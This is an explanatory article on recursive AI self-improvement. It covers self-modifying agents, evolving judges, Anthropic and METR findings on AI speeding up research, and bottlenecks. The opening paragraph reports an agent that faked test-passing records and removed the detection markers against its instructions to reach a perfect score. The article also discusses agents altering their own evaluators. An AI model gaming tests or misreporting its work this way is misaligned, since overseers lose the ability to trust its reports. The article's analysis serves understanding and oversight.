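The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated. In some cases an agent wrote a false record of running and passing tests, then relied on that record later. To discourage this, the researchers created a score that used special markers to detect the false records. In some runs the agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and one such version got a perfect score. Sakana AI noticed because people could inspect every change.

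An agent that can alter its own evaluator can always improve its score by making the test easier. Keeping the evaluator fixed and out of reach prevents this, but once the agents can pass the whole test, their scores no longer show which of two good agents is better. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, is quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) as saying that such an agent can "only get as good as the test that scores it". That's a little too strong, since an agent could improve by luck after its test stopped helping, but nobody could rely on that.

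AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem because its opponent, an earlier version of itself, improved along with it, while the rules of Go stayed fixed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried something similar for work that has no such rules. Their system breeds agents that do a task and other agents that judge the results:

1. For a period, one judge stays frozen, and its verdicts help to decide which working agents to develop further.
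2. Meanwhile, the system breeds rival judges and tests them on examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have already marked.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the judge only if it scores higher on those examples.
4. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old judge, because a mark from a strict judge doesn't mean the same as one from a lenient judge.

If each judge's measured score is within two points of its true score, the new judge can be at most four points worse than the old one. That would happen if the old judge's true score were two points higher than measured and the new judge's were two points lower.

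On DeepSWE, a harder programming test, an agent bred in this way passed 82.1 per cent of tasks it had never seen. An agent bred with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8 per cent with a standard harness and the same low reasoning-effort setting. Astra reached 83.0 per cent without any breeding when it reasoned for longer, so users could also get much of the gain by using more computing power.

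The evidence is weaker for writing scientific papers. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from the bred writers, up from 21.8 per cent. This shows that the writers got better at producing papers AI reviewers accept, but people might disagree with the panel. Iacob and colleagues did reduce AI reviewers' known tendency to favour writing by AI. They collected AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them, until a judge was equally strict with human and AI papers.

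People still supply the trusted answers, choose the tasks and set the scoring program. If AI systems did research that nobody could grade, the trusted answers would have to come from somewhere else, such as computer-checked proofs or experiments.

### When one test is a whole training run

These agents could try many variants because each test took fairly little computation. Improving the language model itself usually means training it again. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an AI system edits the recipe for the later stages of training a model with 30 billion weights, including the code and the mix of data. Each trial runs those stages in full, so the system can't simply retry after a failure, as it could with a tiny model.

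*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test fewer proposals. A second model predicts how much each proposal would help, and the model making the proposals learns mostly from these predictions. The researchers test only a few proposals and use the results to correct the second model. Suppose a training run takes a day and a prediction takes a minute. Testing a thousand proposals one after another would take nearly three years, but ranking them would take less than 17 hours, and testing the best five would take five more days.

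Predicting whether a proposal will succeed before anyone tests it goes part of the way to design. But a predictor may have learned which kinds of proposal tend to work without representing why, like an experienced farmer who can pick out a good cow at a glance. Such a predictor is most likely to fail on proposals unlike any it has learned from, which would include a major invention.

### Writing code and running experiments

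AI companies use their own models for far more than these self-contained searches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

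In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without it. Such estimates are unreliable. METR (2026) had examined an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds them up.

Experiments with a fixed goal give clearer evidence. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that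 Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents proposed the experiments too. They worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers performs better than the weak model, and the researchers measured how much of that gap the strong model closed when it learned from the weak model instead. Two people spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of work between them and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

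OpenAI also said in early 2026 that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected the company to have AI "research interns" by September that could meaningfully speed up its researchers. But a model can help build itself by finding faults in training code, which is much less than designing the model.

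### Choosing what to study

Choosing a research direction is harder to test, because nobody knows how the other choices would have turned out. Anthropic approximated a test using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only what had happened before each moment, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion.

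Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. With 129 cases, each figure could be off by about eight points. The test also favours the models, since it uses only moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. These results suggest that Claude can often notice a poor plan but seldom improves on a good one. They also concern the next step in a project, a much smaller decision than which project to start.

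In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task someone gives it, working from a general instruction under human supervision. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise reported in August that people were choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computers.

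### A whole successor

No company has reported an AI system that produced its own successor from start to finish. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, calls recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon", but he was speaking "in the broadest sense", which includes people using one model to help make the next. By that standard, much of the computer industry has been improving itself for decades, because engineers use each generation of chips to design the next.

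*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, that the improvements from one cycle must increase the capacity to make further improvements. AI doing a larger share of the work isn't enough to show this. AI agents, people and automatic tests can form the loop together, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that get better at one task, systems that keep their improvements, and systems that improve how they improve.

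In September 2026, researchers in China published a five-level scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead most of the development at the lower levels and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. According to the summary in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvements that someone else has chosen, and an AI at the highest level improves the improvement process itself. That paper's own system, which helps robots build up reusable skills, has features of the first three levels, and the paper does not claim that it reaches the fifth.

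The scale is useful because a system can be far ahead on one kind of work and behind on another. Claude's work on faster training code belongs near the bottom, however impressive the result, because people set the goal. The agents in *Hyperagents* edit their own method of improvement, which is a feature of the top level, but they do so in a small, enclosed setting and use a language model that someone else built. A high level on the scale therefore doesn't mean a system can build a powerful AI.

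Even if AI systems built a successor without human help, they would probably design only part of it. In Byrnes's terms, they would design the learning program, and training would still have to find the weights.

### How much faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This is the best outside evidence so far about work that companies mostly keep secret, but Salvaggio doubted that the doubling was self-improvement. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described another report, published in October, as a rare look at how such companies pursue self-improving AI.

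METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. The size of the speedup is less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

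If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. That is a large effect, but the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, for which selection works best.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of its research speed as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right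 now*, argues that Anthropic has crossed it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling can't show whether the acceleration will compound, because a company that had just automated the easiest half of its work would see the same jump and then slow down.

### What could hold the loop back?

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times as fast and nothing else changes, then

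overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Suppose AI made coding at Anthropic eight times as fast and had no other effect. Progress would double only if coding had been about 57 per cent of the work. Making coding infinitely fast after that would raise the overall speedup only from 2 times to about 2.3 times, because the other 43 per cent of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic already faces this problem, since Claude produces code faster than people can review it and employees have more ideas than the company can pursue.

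The sceptics suggest that human judgement or experiments could be the bottleneck. People still decide what to work on and which results to believe, and experiments take computing power and time no matter who proposes them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines such limits in a mathematical model. In that model, self-improvement depends on how much of an AI system's gain in research ability survives the whole development process, how long that process takes, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

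Anthropic replies that great ideas matter less than people think. Inventions like the transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. If people only had to choose directions, each could direct much more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will acquire research judgement as they have acquired other abilities, though the 20 per cent result shows that they were still far from having it in the spring.

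This reply amounts to a claim that AI research works mainly by selection. That weakens Chiang's objection, but it makes the limit on experiments matter more. AI can loosen that limit only by choosing tests better or by making each test take less time or compute. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in training time is a small example of making tests faster. If it could repeat that saving every round, training time would halve after 69 rounds, but each part of the program has only so much waste to remove.

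Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. However, a bottleneck may not be obvious until a company reaches it.

### Three futures and a 14-day wait

Anthropic describes three ways this could go:

- The trend stalls, perhaps because research judgement doesn't improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely.
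- AI does most of the development while people set the directions and judge the results. Companies become far more productive, but human review and other slow steps limit them. Anthropic thinks this is where the evidence points.
- AI systems build their own successors. The pace then depends on computing power and on how efficiently the systems use it, and people mainly supervise and check.

Anthropic sells the models whose abilities it describes, and its model Claude judged some of the results. But Anthropic also says that slowing down would probably be good if rival developers verifiably did the same. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting the outcome of recursive self-improvement. He uses game theory to analyse a company's choice to start it, since a rival faces the same choice.

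On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small step of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait lengthens the loop between one model and the next, but probably not by much, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made their work 10 per cent faster, they would lose a little over a day of progress. They would lose much more if each model were several times as good at research as the last.
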